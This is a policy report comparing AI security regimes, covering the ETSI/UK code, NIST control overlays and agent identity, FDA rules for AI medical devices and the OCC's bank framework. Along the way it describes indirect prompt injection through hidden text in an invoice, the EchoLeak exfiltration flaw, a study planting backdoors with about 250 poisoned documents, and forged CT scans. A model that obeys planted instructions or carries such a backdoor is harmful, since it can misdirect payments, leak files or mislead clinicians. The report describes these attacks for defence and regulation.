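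This advice became a set of numbered provisions in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The government had always planned to submit the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, as the basis for a global standard. In a 2024 consultation, 80 per cent of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. ETSI issued its version as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards bodies from more than 30 countries then gave their views on it, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). The Slovenian edition, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), records that ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and that countries had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

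ETSI changed little of the UK code's wording. It mainly added a link between the standard's roles and those in the EU AI Act. "Developers" can be providers under the Act, and "system operators" can be deployers, or providers if they change the system.

In 2023, NCSC and CISA told providers to make the most secure setting the default and to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. No provision in the code or the standard repeats either point. Both would have been useful to Copilot's customers, who had little means of checking whether EchoLeak had harmed them. Some critics blamed the default settings for those customers' exposure.

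The phrase "European standard" can also mislead, because following EN 304 223 does not give a developer the presumption of conformity with the AI Act that a harmonised standard such as prEN 18282 could bring. ETSI says its standard is positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions and has mapped it to the Act, which may save developers some work. But the Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists "None" under directives or regulations.

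### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

The standard's 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Four concern design. They require a company to train its staff in AI security, weigh the risks before it builds, analyse threats, and keep people responsible for what the system does. Five concern development and cover asset tracking, infrastructure security, supply chains, documentation and testing. One concerns deployment and deals mainly with what users need to know. Two concern maintenance, which consists of updates and monitoring, and the last concerns the end of the system's life.

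Each principle has provisions that use either "shall", which marks a requirement, or "should", which marks a recommendation. The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so a company that ignores a "shall" provision breaks no law but can't honestly claim to follow the code. It can still make that claim if it ignores a "should" provision.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported 72 trackable provisions in the April specification, and the final standard has the same number. Of these, 49 are requirements, meaning they contain at least one "shall", and 23 are only recommendations. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, as are 12 of the 14 on training and secure design, but only three of the ten on testing and monitoring are. The standard therefore requires relatively little testing and monitoring,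 the two activities that would best show whether a system resists attack.

ETSI (2025) divides the work among three main roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators build it into their organisation's infrastructure. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. In the invoice case, the model developer and the software firm are both developers, and the wholesaler is the system operator. The wholesaler is also a data custodian, because its finance staff maintain the list of approved suppliers.

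| Subject | Developer | System operator | Data custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Analyse them; tell operators which ones it can't resolve | Analyse them for its own set-up; pass warnings to users | No specific duty |
| Assets | Keep an inventory, including connections | Same | Same |
| Supply chain and data | Record the origin of public training data; release hashes of model components | Justify in writing any poorly documented model it uses | Ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its data |
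| Testing | Test before release; should share the findings | Test before deployment, with the developer's support | No specific duty |
| Users | Give operators the information they need | Explain data use, limitations and likely failures | No specific duty |
| Updates | Supply patches where possible and notify operators | Deliver patches; announce model changes in advance | No specific duty |
| Monitoring | Should watch for changes in behaviour | Log system and user actions; should analyse the logs | No specific duty |
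| Disclosure and recovery | Publish a policy for reporting flaws; test an incident plan | Same | No specific duty |
| Disposal | Securely delete data and configuration | Same | Take part in the decision |

For the wholesaler, the duty to pass on unresolved threats is probably the most valuable. A developer that knows its model sometimes follows hidden instructions has to tell the firms that build on it, and the wholesaler then has to warn its own staff. ETSI recommends that the warning describe the possible impact and what to do about it. A frank notice would have led the wholesaler to cap daily payments without doing its own testing.

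A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how and why. The provision on threat models names data poisoning, model inversion (working out training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the reasons AI needs its own standard, but no provision mentions it. The general duty to withstand adversarial attacks covers it, as does the rule that an AI system gets only the permissions it needs. However, a firm that worked only from the listed examples would overlook indirect prompt injection, such as hidden text in an invoice.

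An inventory for the agent would list the model version, the standing instructions, the supplier list, the inbox and the payment service, and the connections between them. Without it, the wholesaler could hardly tell which tests to repeat after a change. The wholesaler can also use the list when it retires the agent and has to delete the data and configuration. ETSI doesn't mention the agent's credentials for the payment service, which would be more useful to an intruder than old invoices.

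### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can check two of the requirements on their own. They can look on a company's website for its policy for reporting flaws. Developers must also release cryptographic hashes of the model components they hand over, so anyone who receives a component can test whether it is genuine. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and an altered file will not match the released hash.

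Most of the other useful evidence stays inside the companies. Threat models, inventories, logs, audit trails and recovery exercises all leave dated records, but a customer or auditor can examine them only with the company's consent, which the standard does little to secure. Developers must test their systems before release. Sharing the findings with operators, letting operators see the design documents and hiring independent testers are only recommended (the provisions use "should"), so a developer could meet every requirement without showing the wholesaler a test result.

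Several provisions only describe conduct. Companies must make staff "maintain awareness" of AI threats and should encourage employees to report risks. A training register would show little more than attendance. The most important requirement, and the hardest to check, is that developers and operators ensure their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. The standard doesn't specify an attacker or a pass mark, and if Vassilev's theorem about guardrails is right, no developer can fully meet the requirement. ETSI partly concedes this in a later provision by acknowledging that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk despite the controls.

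A companion specification, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess conformity. ETSI was still developing it in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Its value will depend on whether it calls for testing the system with attacks or only for reviewing documents.

### Poisoned training data

The standard has good reason to be strict about the supply chain, because some attacks happen before a deployer sees the model. In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a short trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The researchers wanted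 to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. Here the intended behaviour was to produce nonsense.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, but 100 didn't work reliably. The number was the same even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up less than a twentieth as much of its training data. Almost anyone could put 250 pages on the web, whereas many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of pages.

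Gibberish output is a nuisance rather than a theft, and leading commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. A real attacker would also have to get the pages past the developer's filters, and later training might weaken the backdoor. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. In those tests, the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests.

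Adding good data may not reliably fix poisoning either. Clean examples that contrast with the poisoned ones could even strengthen a backdoor by teaching the model when to misbehave. If every example that mentions one supplier ends in a wrong payment and all the others end correctly, the model can easily learn to link the supplier's name with the wrong payment. A firm therefore can't assume that mixing its own clean invoices into a doubtful data set makes the model safer.

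A deployer can't count on finding such a backdoor by testing, because the model passes its tests unless one of them includes the trigger phrase. A three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 20,000 could be any of eight trillion phrases, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 250 years. Specialists who can inspect the weights have better methods, but these aren't dependable, and a company that rents its model doesn't have the weights.

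ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so they have to document where their public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. They should also record at least the source, such as each page's web address, and the date and time of collection. Suppose a researcher reports in March that somebody planted poisoned pages on a technical forum the previous summer. A developer with such a log can check whether it collected those pages and warn its customers within a day. A developer that recorded only "public web data" can't check this, even though it may have met the mandatory "shall" requirement.

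Even a good log proves only that the model was exposed to the pages, which may have had no effect. A web address doesn't show what the page contained on the day of collection unless the developer also kept a copy or a hash. Hashes of the model reveal only tampering that happened after the developer computed them, so a model that learned from poisoned pages will still match its published hash. The wholesaler's best protection is again the payment service, which refuses an unlisted account whether hidden text or a backdoor prompted the request.

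### The American overlays

American officials helped to write the 2023 guidelines, but NIST is now adapting an existing catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, instead of writing a new list for AI. Federal agencies already have to apply the catalogue to their own systems, and many contractors have to meet it under their contracts. NIST intends the controls to protect against human error and natural disasters as well as hostile attack. The catalogue has more than a thousand controls and refinements, far more than any one system needs, so an organisation starts from a low, moderate or high baseline and adjusts it.

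An overlay is a ready-made set of security controls adjusted for one type of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance produced by tailoring a baseline.

For example, control AC-6, on least privilege, requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access that their tasks need. An enhancement, AC-6(7), adds a periodic review of privileges but leaves blank how often it happens and which groups of users it covers. An overlay for agents might fill these blanks with "every month" and "all AI agents", and add guidance that a connection to email counts as a privilege. An assessor could then ask the wholesaler for last month's review and compare it with the agent's live permissions. ETSI's rule on permissions has much the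 same purpose but gives the assessor no date to check. NIST's companion volume, SP 800-53A, provides procedures for assessing each control through documents, interviews and tests.

The contents of that overlay are invented, because the real one didn't exist in late 2026. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five planned use cases. The project was called COSAiS ("Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems") until 20 October, and older documents use that name.

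| Planned overlay | An example of such a system | Published by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting and using a generative assistant or language model | An office assistant such as Copilot | Concept paper only |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A model that forecasts late payments | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Using a single agent | The invoice agent | Concept paper only |
| Using several agents together | An invoice agent that takes requests from a purchasing agent | Concept paper only |
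| Security controls for AI developers | A company that trains and hosts models | Concept paper only |

Fourteen months after the concept paper, the page listed no complete draft of any overlay. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) had scheduled the first two draft reports for the quarter that ended in June. NIST released its draft taxonomy of attacks on agents in November, so US guidance on how agents fail is further along than US guidance on which controls to apply.

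In the outline, NIST also assumes that an organisation has already put the moderate baseline of nearly 300 controls and enhancements in place. A federal agency or a large bank, with staff and auditors who know the catalogue, can build on that baseline. The wholesaler almost certainly can't, and would do better with ETSI's 16 pages. NIST seems aware of the difficulty, since it invited suggestions for other ways to decide which controls to assume are in place. It also plans to link the catalogue to its current guidance on secure development of generative AI, so that developers can extend their existing security practices.

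### Identity for agents

NIST has made more progress on the narrower problem of how a computer system can tell that an agent is acting, and for whom. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that asked industry basic questions, including how agents differ from other software and what information should accompany an agent's identity.

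NIST's August post *Back to the Future* draws on the replies to describe companies repeating mistakes that security staff have fought for decades. A common shortcut is to give an agent an employee's password. If the agent then makes a payment, the logs record it as the employee's, and nobody can prove otherwise. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

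Developers also equip agents with access keys that stay valid for months and work for whoever holds them. These keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A safer credential expires quickly and works only for one service and one kind of task. With some protocols, holders must also prove they have a separate secret key, so a thief can't use a stolen token (a digital pass that grants access) without that key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens.

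For the invoice agent, the wholesaler could issue a token each time a clerk starts the weekly payment run. The token might last 15 minutes, work only with the payment service, and contain the names of both the clerk and the agent. An outsider could then check the token's settings to see what the agent could reach, and the log to see on whose authority it acted.

A separate identity wouldn't make the agent harder to deceive. An agent that obeys a fraudulent invoice presents a valid token, so the request looks authorised to the payment service. Asking a person to confirm every step is a poor remedy. NIST compares it to the attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the victim approves one out of habit. Agents can also ask people for information, and an agent given a person's password could impersonate them, which separate identities should prevent.

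According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project also doesn't cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later work may. Such agents will become common. If a supplier's agent writes to the wholesaler's agent to dispute a bill, the wholesaler will have no NIST guidance on how to treat the supplier's agent. Shops and banks have a similar problem when customers give their passwords to an agent, because the business may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Booth (2026) added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* to the series in October.

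### The case for and against a voluntary baseline

Voluntary texts can be agreed quickly. ETSI adopted the European standard a little over ten months after the UK code, while the draft standard for the AI Act reached its public enquiry nine months late and is still unpublished. Drafting is easier when nobody faces a fine, since the drafters can leave words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" for each company to interpret. The voluntary texts also cover systems that legislators left out, including the invoice agent.

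A buyer can make the standard binding through a contract. If the software firm promises the wholesaler that it will follow EN 304 223, ignoring a "shall" requirement becomes a breach of contract. The standard encourages this, because a company that uses an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider also follows the standard. A careful buyer would also turn some recommendations into contract terms, especially those on sharing test findings, using independent testers and recording the source and date of training data. A government department could insist on these terms, but a wholesaler that rents a model indirectly from one of the largest AI companies has little bargaining power and will mostly have to choose among the terms on offer.

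ETSI predicts lower compliance costs and wide adoption, but its article gives no figures for either. The companies that most need a baseline are also the least likely to adopt one. A contract protects only the parties to it, not the suppliers whom an attacker might defraud through the wholesaler's agent. The standard does little for those suppliers, because it lets system operators choose controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk.

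Britain has dealt with this problem before, for internet-connected household products. The government published a voluntary code in 2018, also with 13 headings, and ETSI turned it into a European standard. Too many manufacturers ignored the code, so Parliament passed a law in 2022. Since April 2024, three of the headings have been compulsory. Manufacturers may no longer ship products with a universal default password, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. An outsider can check all three without the manufacturer's cooperation. Outsiders can already check the AI standard's published disclosure policy and hashes in the same way, and a dated record of training sources would come close to that if developers had to show it to a regulator.

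## Medical devices: security evidence before sale

Before a company can sell most new connected medical devices in the United States, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that they are secure. Congress created this rule in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and it has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. Makers must have processes that provide "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". FDA staff review the evidence before the device goes on sale, whereas the maker of a CV-sorting tool in Europe will assess its own compliance.

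The rule covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features an attacker might exploit. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets "can connect" broadly. A Bluetooth radio or a USB port is enough, even if the maker never intended the device to go online, because somebody may connect it anyway.

Many AI products meet this definition. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

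### What the maker submits

The statute requires makers to plan for flaws found after sale, supply patches, and provide a software bill of materials. The FDA has issued nonbinding guidance on the other evidence it expects, so a maker may offer different evidence if it satisfies the statute.

| Evidence | What the FDA expects | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for flaws found after sale | Who looks for new flaws and how often, how quickly patches will follow, and how outsiders can report a flaw | Statute |
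| Patches | Regular updates for known unacceptable flaws; for critical ones, a patch as soon as possible | Statute |
| Software bill of materials | Every software component, with the date when its supplier will stop supporting it | Statute for the list; guidance for the dates |
| Threat model | Possible attacks on the whole system, including through suppliers and maintenance | Guidance |
| Test reports | Evidence that the protections work, results of deliberate attacks, and how independent the testers were | Guidance |
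| Design diagrams | All connections, the route that updates take, and how one attack could harm many patients | Guidance |

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the software components in a product, including open-source code and whatever that code depends on. If a researcher finds a flaw in a common program for decoding images, a hospital with these lists can quickly search for the devices that contain the program instead of having to ask every manufacturer.

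The FDA recommends that device makers assume an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay messages. A maker therefore can't rely on the hospital's firewall to show that its device is secure. This threat model is stricter than anything in ETSI's standard, which doesn't specify an attacker.

Security risk also has to be assessed differently from ordinary safety risk. A maker can use past failures to estimate how often a pump's motor will fail, but the FDA doesn't think historical data can show how likely an attack is. It asks makers to judge how easily someone could exploit each flaw, and to expect exploitation to become easier over the device's life. For example, a flaw that a penetration tester (someone hired to break in) exploited before the sale will probably be easier for criminals to exploit five years later.

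### What the FDA can do

The FDA can refuse to accept a submission that lacks the required information. Makers had until 1 October 2023 to prepare for such refusals, according to FDA policy quoted by Drata, a compliance-software company. If the information is weak, the FDA can ask for more and then deny authorisation. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks encryption against a newly discovered threat. If the maker's further data were inadequate, the agency would probably find the software "not substantially equivalent", which would keep it off the market under 510(k).

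A maker that fails to maintain its security processes or supply patches after the sale commits a prohibited act under the statute. Poor security instructions can also make a device "misbranded", which is a separate violation.

Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) points to another risk for makers, the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money through false claims. In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million, without a finding of liability, to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses. The government argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems.

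### What the FDA adds for AI

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the model attacks already familiar from other AI systems and suggests controls for each.

- **Poisoning.** The maker should authenticate and clean its training data, look for anomalies, and use hashes to detect tampering.
- **Evasion.** Against altered scans, the FDA suggests strict input checks and adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples. Because this training can reduce accuracy on ordinary scans, makers should explain how they handled the trade-off.
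- **Theft.** The suggested controls include access limits, encryption and hidden watermarks. A watermark may help the maker prove ownership afterwards, but it doesn't prevent copying.

The recommended tests are less specific to AI. At a minimum, the FDA recommends penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed input to see whether it fails. A scan altered to hide a tumour is still a well-formed file, so a tool could pass every fuzz test and miss the tumour. A penetration tester could try that attack, but one hired to break into the server may never test the model. However, makers must explain why their tests suit the model's risks, which gives an FDA reviewer a reason to ask for more.

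FDA reviewers already seem to be asking about AI security. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in security questions specific to AI, some about products with nothing more than a USB port, but gives no numbers. It also mentions AAMI CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised technical report that lists 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices and gives makers a more detailed starting point than the draft guidance.

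That guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. A year earlier, it had been on the agency's second-tier list. The general cybersecurity guidance is final. The FDA reissued it on 3 February 2026, partly to match a new rule on manufacturers' quality systems, according to the professional society RAPS.

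### Updating a scan-reading tool

A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission, which works poorly for a model that improves every few months. The 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (first finalized in December 2024, reissued in August 2025) recommends that makers describe the planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission, even if software makes it automatically.

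Suppose a company sells a tool that marks possible tumours on chest CT scans. The tool's approved plan allows retraining on images from new scanner models. Eighteen months after authorisation, the company retrains the tool on 40,000 scans from six hospitals. It would then need to refresh most of the evidence in its security case to keep the case current.

| Evidence | How the update could undermine it | What the maker refreshes |
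|---|---|---|
| Record of training data | One of the six hospitals may have supplied altered or mislabelled scans | Source, date and hash of each batch; a search for odd labels |
| Clinical test | The model may read new scanners better and old ones worse | Results for each scanner type, on unused scans from other hospitals |
| Attack tests | The model may be easier to deceive even if it is more accurate | Old attacks repeated, and new ones designed for the new model |
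| Software bill of materials | The new model may need a different software library | A new list, checked for known flaws |
| Update route | Someone could substitute a different model file | A digital signature, and a test that the tool rejects altered files |
| Instructions | The hospital may not know which model it is using | Version number, date and any new limitations |

The attack tests are the easiest to leave out, because the clinical results may look excellent without them. For example, testers might alter 300 scans that contain tumours and find that the old model misses 12 of the tumours and the new one misses 60, although the new model is more accurate on ordinary scans. A maker that ran only the clinical test would release the update. The plan should state in advance which attack result would stop a release.

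The FDA might not see that result. Makers submit security evidence under section 524B when they apply for authorisation, but an update that follows an approved plan needs no new application. Although makers must still monitor the device and supply patches, no reviewer checks the new model's resistance to attack before hospitals receive it.

Even when a change needs a submission, the maker may get a lighter security review. The FDA lists "a change to an algorithm", without changes to architecture, software structure or connectivity, among the changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. For such changes, makers can mostly refer to their earlier plan, report any critical flaws, and supply a software bill of materials. This is reasonable for a corrected formula in an infusion pump but harder to justify for a retrained model, because training can change how the model responds to an attack while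 the surrounding code stays the same. The software bill of materials wouldn't reveal the problem, since it lists software components and not the scans used to train the model. The agency says it will consider known security concerns for any type of change, so a reviewer could still ask for attack tests.

### What the hospital must provide

Section 524B places its duties on the company that applies to sell the device, not on the hospital that uses it. But much of the system's security depends on the hospital, as Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated in *CT-GAN* (2019). They trained a model to add convincing tumours to lung scans or remove real ones. Three radiologists who didn't know about the attack diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the scans with added tumours and found none in 94 per cent of those with tumours removed. Most of the forgeries still fooled them after the researchers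 told them about the attack. An AI screening tool was also highly susceptible.

With a hospital's permission, the team also intercepted and altered scans on the hospital's working network. A tool that reads an altered scan may be working as designed, so better attack tests on the model wouldn't solve the problem. The maker has to support encrypted and authenticated connections, and the hospital has to switch them on between the scanner, the archive and the tool.

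The hospital should also put the tool on a separate part of its network, where it can reach only the scan archive, the radiologists' workstations and the maker's update server. The FDA wants makers to supply a list of the device's connections and their approved destinations, which a hospital can turn into firewall rules. A dated test showing that an ordinary office computer could not reach the tool is useful evidence.

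To control access, the hospital needs a named account for each person, because a shared password on a note beside the workstation would undo much of the maker's security work. It also needs a current list of who can change the tool's settings, and it should keep the maker's remote-support account disabled until an engineer needs it.

Patching depends on both the device maker and the hospital. The FDA asks makers to track how long they take to produce a patch and, as far as they know, how long the patch takes to reach devices in use. A hospital may postpone installation because it can't spare the device, or because its staff want to test the patch first. It should record the installed version and the reason for any delay, and restrict the device's connections further while it waits. It should also have a replacement plan before the maker's support ends.

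If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, federal rules require the hospital to report it to both the FDA and the maker. The hospital must also report serious injuries to the maker. Both kinds of report are normally due within ten working days. The rules don't require hospitals to report malfunctions that harmed nobody, though an investigator would want those reports too. If a radiologist notices a forged scan before treatment begins, the hospital should still send the maker the scan, the logs and the model version, because other hospitals may be receiving similar forgeries.

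A large university hospital can probably do all this, but a rural clinic with one IT employee may not be able to. The FDA accepts makers passing a risk to users only if those users have the information and ability to handle it. It also tells makers to plan for the least secure network they expect. The company selling the scan tool should therefore turn encryption on by default and make the tool reject unsigned updates, so that clinics don't have to configure these protections.

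### How the rule has worked, and the objections to it

There is little public evidence on the results of these security reviews. The FDA's database of 510(k) decisions lists the devices it cleared, so outsiders can't use it to count those refused over security. The Congressional Research Service counts authorised AI devices but gives no figure for security refusals. Hogan Lovells' account suggests that reviewers now ask more demanding questions, but it doesn't show that the resulting devices are harder to attack.

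Recall counts wouldn't show whether section 524B has made devices more secure either. A rise in security recalls after 2023 could mean that devices had become worse or that makers had started looking for flaws. Recalls do show how burdensome a late repair can be. In 2017, well before section 524B, Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States for a security update that patients had to visit a clinic to receive. A better measure of the rule's effect would compare similar devices authorised before and after it on their results in the same attack tests and on how long patches took to reach hospitals. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor Hogan Lovells reports such a comparison.

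Device makers' most obvious complaint is cost. A small company has to pay for threat modelling and independent testing, and commit to years of patches, before it knows whether its product will sell. The FDA answers that the evidence should increase with the risk, so an unconnected thermometer needs much less than one that helps control a patient's treatment. This mainly helps makers of simple devices, because a start-up with a networked scan reader still has to do most of the work.

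Makers usually don't need the FDA's permission for a change that only strengthens security, so critics' further worry that review slows updates is mostly misplaced for ordinary security patches. Change plans remove some of the delay for new models, but only by moving the review earlier, before anyone has seen the model that hospitals will receive.

The gap for older devices is more serious. A scanner that the FDA authorised in 2018 falls outside section 524B until its maker changes it enough to need a new submission, and hospitals may use such machines for a decade or more. Older rules on quality systems and misleading labels still apply, but they don't require a software bill of materials. An attacker who enters through the old scanner may be able to reach a newer tool on the same network. Separating the scanner from other systems on the network is the hospital's main protection until it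 can replace the machine.

The Congressional Research Service also reports that some stakeholders want the FDA to have new authority to oversee AI after sale, while others think the existing rules are flexible enough. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs, and Congress has since ordered the agency to report on its powers to monitor deployed AI devices.

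Generative AI will make this dispute more pressing. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

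The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could work for gradual errors, such as declining accuracy as a hospital's patients change, because they accumulate in the records. It is riskier for security, because a generative tool that summarises referral letters could perform well for a year and then follow an instruction hidden in one of them, and earlier monitoring would have given no warning. Makers should therefore run adaptive attack tests before sale, even if the FDA lets them leave some clinical questions until later.

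## Banks and card payments: what the deployer must show

Bank regulators demand security evidence from the bank that uses a system, even if another company built it, whereas the FDA demands it from the company that sells a device. A bank that rents a language model must therefore provide security evidence for software it can't inspect.

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI systems. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the federal government's new name for AI. It fills a gap in the OCC's April guidance on model risk (OCC, 2026), which covered statistical models but left out generative AI and agents because they were new and changing quickly.

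### A guide for examiners, not a rule

Banks don't have to follow the OCC's framework for reviewing their use of super intelligence, or even use it to assess themselves. The OCC says the framework contains no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under its own regulations, the OCC can't take enforcement action over "non-compliance" with guidance, though examiners may cite guidance as an example of sound practice.

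Guidance can still matter in an examination. According to an opinion article in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office found that earlier model-risk guidance was legally a rule. The article predicts that examiners will ask how a bank tests its agents even though no rule or guidance specifies how to test them. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts. If an agent loses a bank's money, the OCC can act under its general power to stop unsafe or unsound banking.

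Examiners now have less room to object before a bank suffers a loss. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the new standards also limit "lookbacks", or reviews of past activity.

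The change has some merit, because an examiner who counts documents may reward a bank for a thick file on an agent that nobody has tested against attacks. But a missing attack test looks like a documentation problem until somebody exploits the weakness, and a payment agent can lose a lot of money in a day. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators in October to drop the limits for a similar reason.

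### Controls that follow the consequences

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by how much agency the bank has given it and by how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, similarly advises banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

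The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. The examples in the table are for an imaginary agent that sends wire transfers.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | The agent may send wires below $10,000 but may not add payees |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | The most it could lose in a day |
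| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | A payment limit enforced outside the agent |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive and a staffed alert desk |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | A stop switch, and staff who can send wires by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls continue to work | Repeated attack tests and an audit of the results |

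Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank's plans under the resilience pillar may also cover outside agents that use the bank's own channels, such as a customer's agent logging in to move money.

The OCC says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal text.

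Suppose the wire agent's only rule is to send the money when a request form for less than $10,000 arrives from a business customer's registered email address. The agent contains no language model, so hidden text can't change what it does. But a thief who has broken into 30 customers' mailboxes could request $9,900 from each account and take $297,000 in a morning, and a bank has no right to reverse a completed wire. The bank's other system, one of the best language models on the market, drafts credit memos for loan officers to check. If it misstates a borrower's debts, an officer may catch the mistake before the bank lends money.

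The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting such uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists factors that a bank could consider when it classifies a use, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the system's autonomy and permissions, the sensitivity of its data and how well people can explain its outputs. The drafting model's outputs are harder to explain, but the wire agent has more autonomy and broader permissions, and its decisions are more consequential and harder to reverse. A bank would therefore probably place the wire agent in a high tier and the drafting model in a low one.

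Until now, a bank could easily have left the wire-transfer agent unreviewed. The OCC's April guidance excludes ordinary rule-based software from its definition of a "model", so a department that reviewed only models would have skipped the agent.

The assurance pillar consists of testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit. The OCC leaves the amount of evidence to judgement, and a bank might reasonably divide that evidence as follows.

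| Component | Wire agent, high tier | Drafting model, low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Independent testers send forged, repeated and split requests before launch and after every change; staff time a drill of the stop switch | Staff compare a sample of memos with the source documents, some of which contain hidden instructions |
| Documentation | A tamper-resistant log of each request, the rule applied and the payment; a record of who changed the rules | The model version and a list of the memos it drafted |
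| Vendor risk | Audit rights, advance notice of changes and incident notice within hours | Standard terms, if they protect the bank's data |
| Internal audit | Auditors repeat some of the tests themselves and report to the board | Auditors check once a year that nobody has widened the tool's permissions |

The OCC pairs internal audit with "independent challenge". Banks use similar terms for criticism from competent people who had no part in building a system and can get it changed. The builders of the wire agent might test only forged email addresses because they had that attack in mind. Someone from the fraud department would ask about genuine addresses that a thief controls.

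The comparison is less convincing for confidentiality. Copilot couldn't make payments, yet attackers could have used the EchoLeak vulnerability to extract a company's most sensitive files. A drafting model belongs in a low tier only while it can't send anything outside the bank. If it reads borrowers' emails and displays images from the web, the bank should move it up a tier and plant marked documents to test for leaks.

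### Evidence from a vendor that the bank can't inspect

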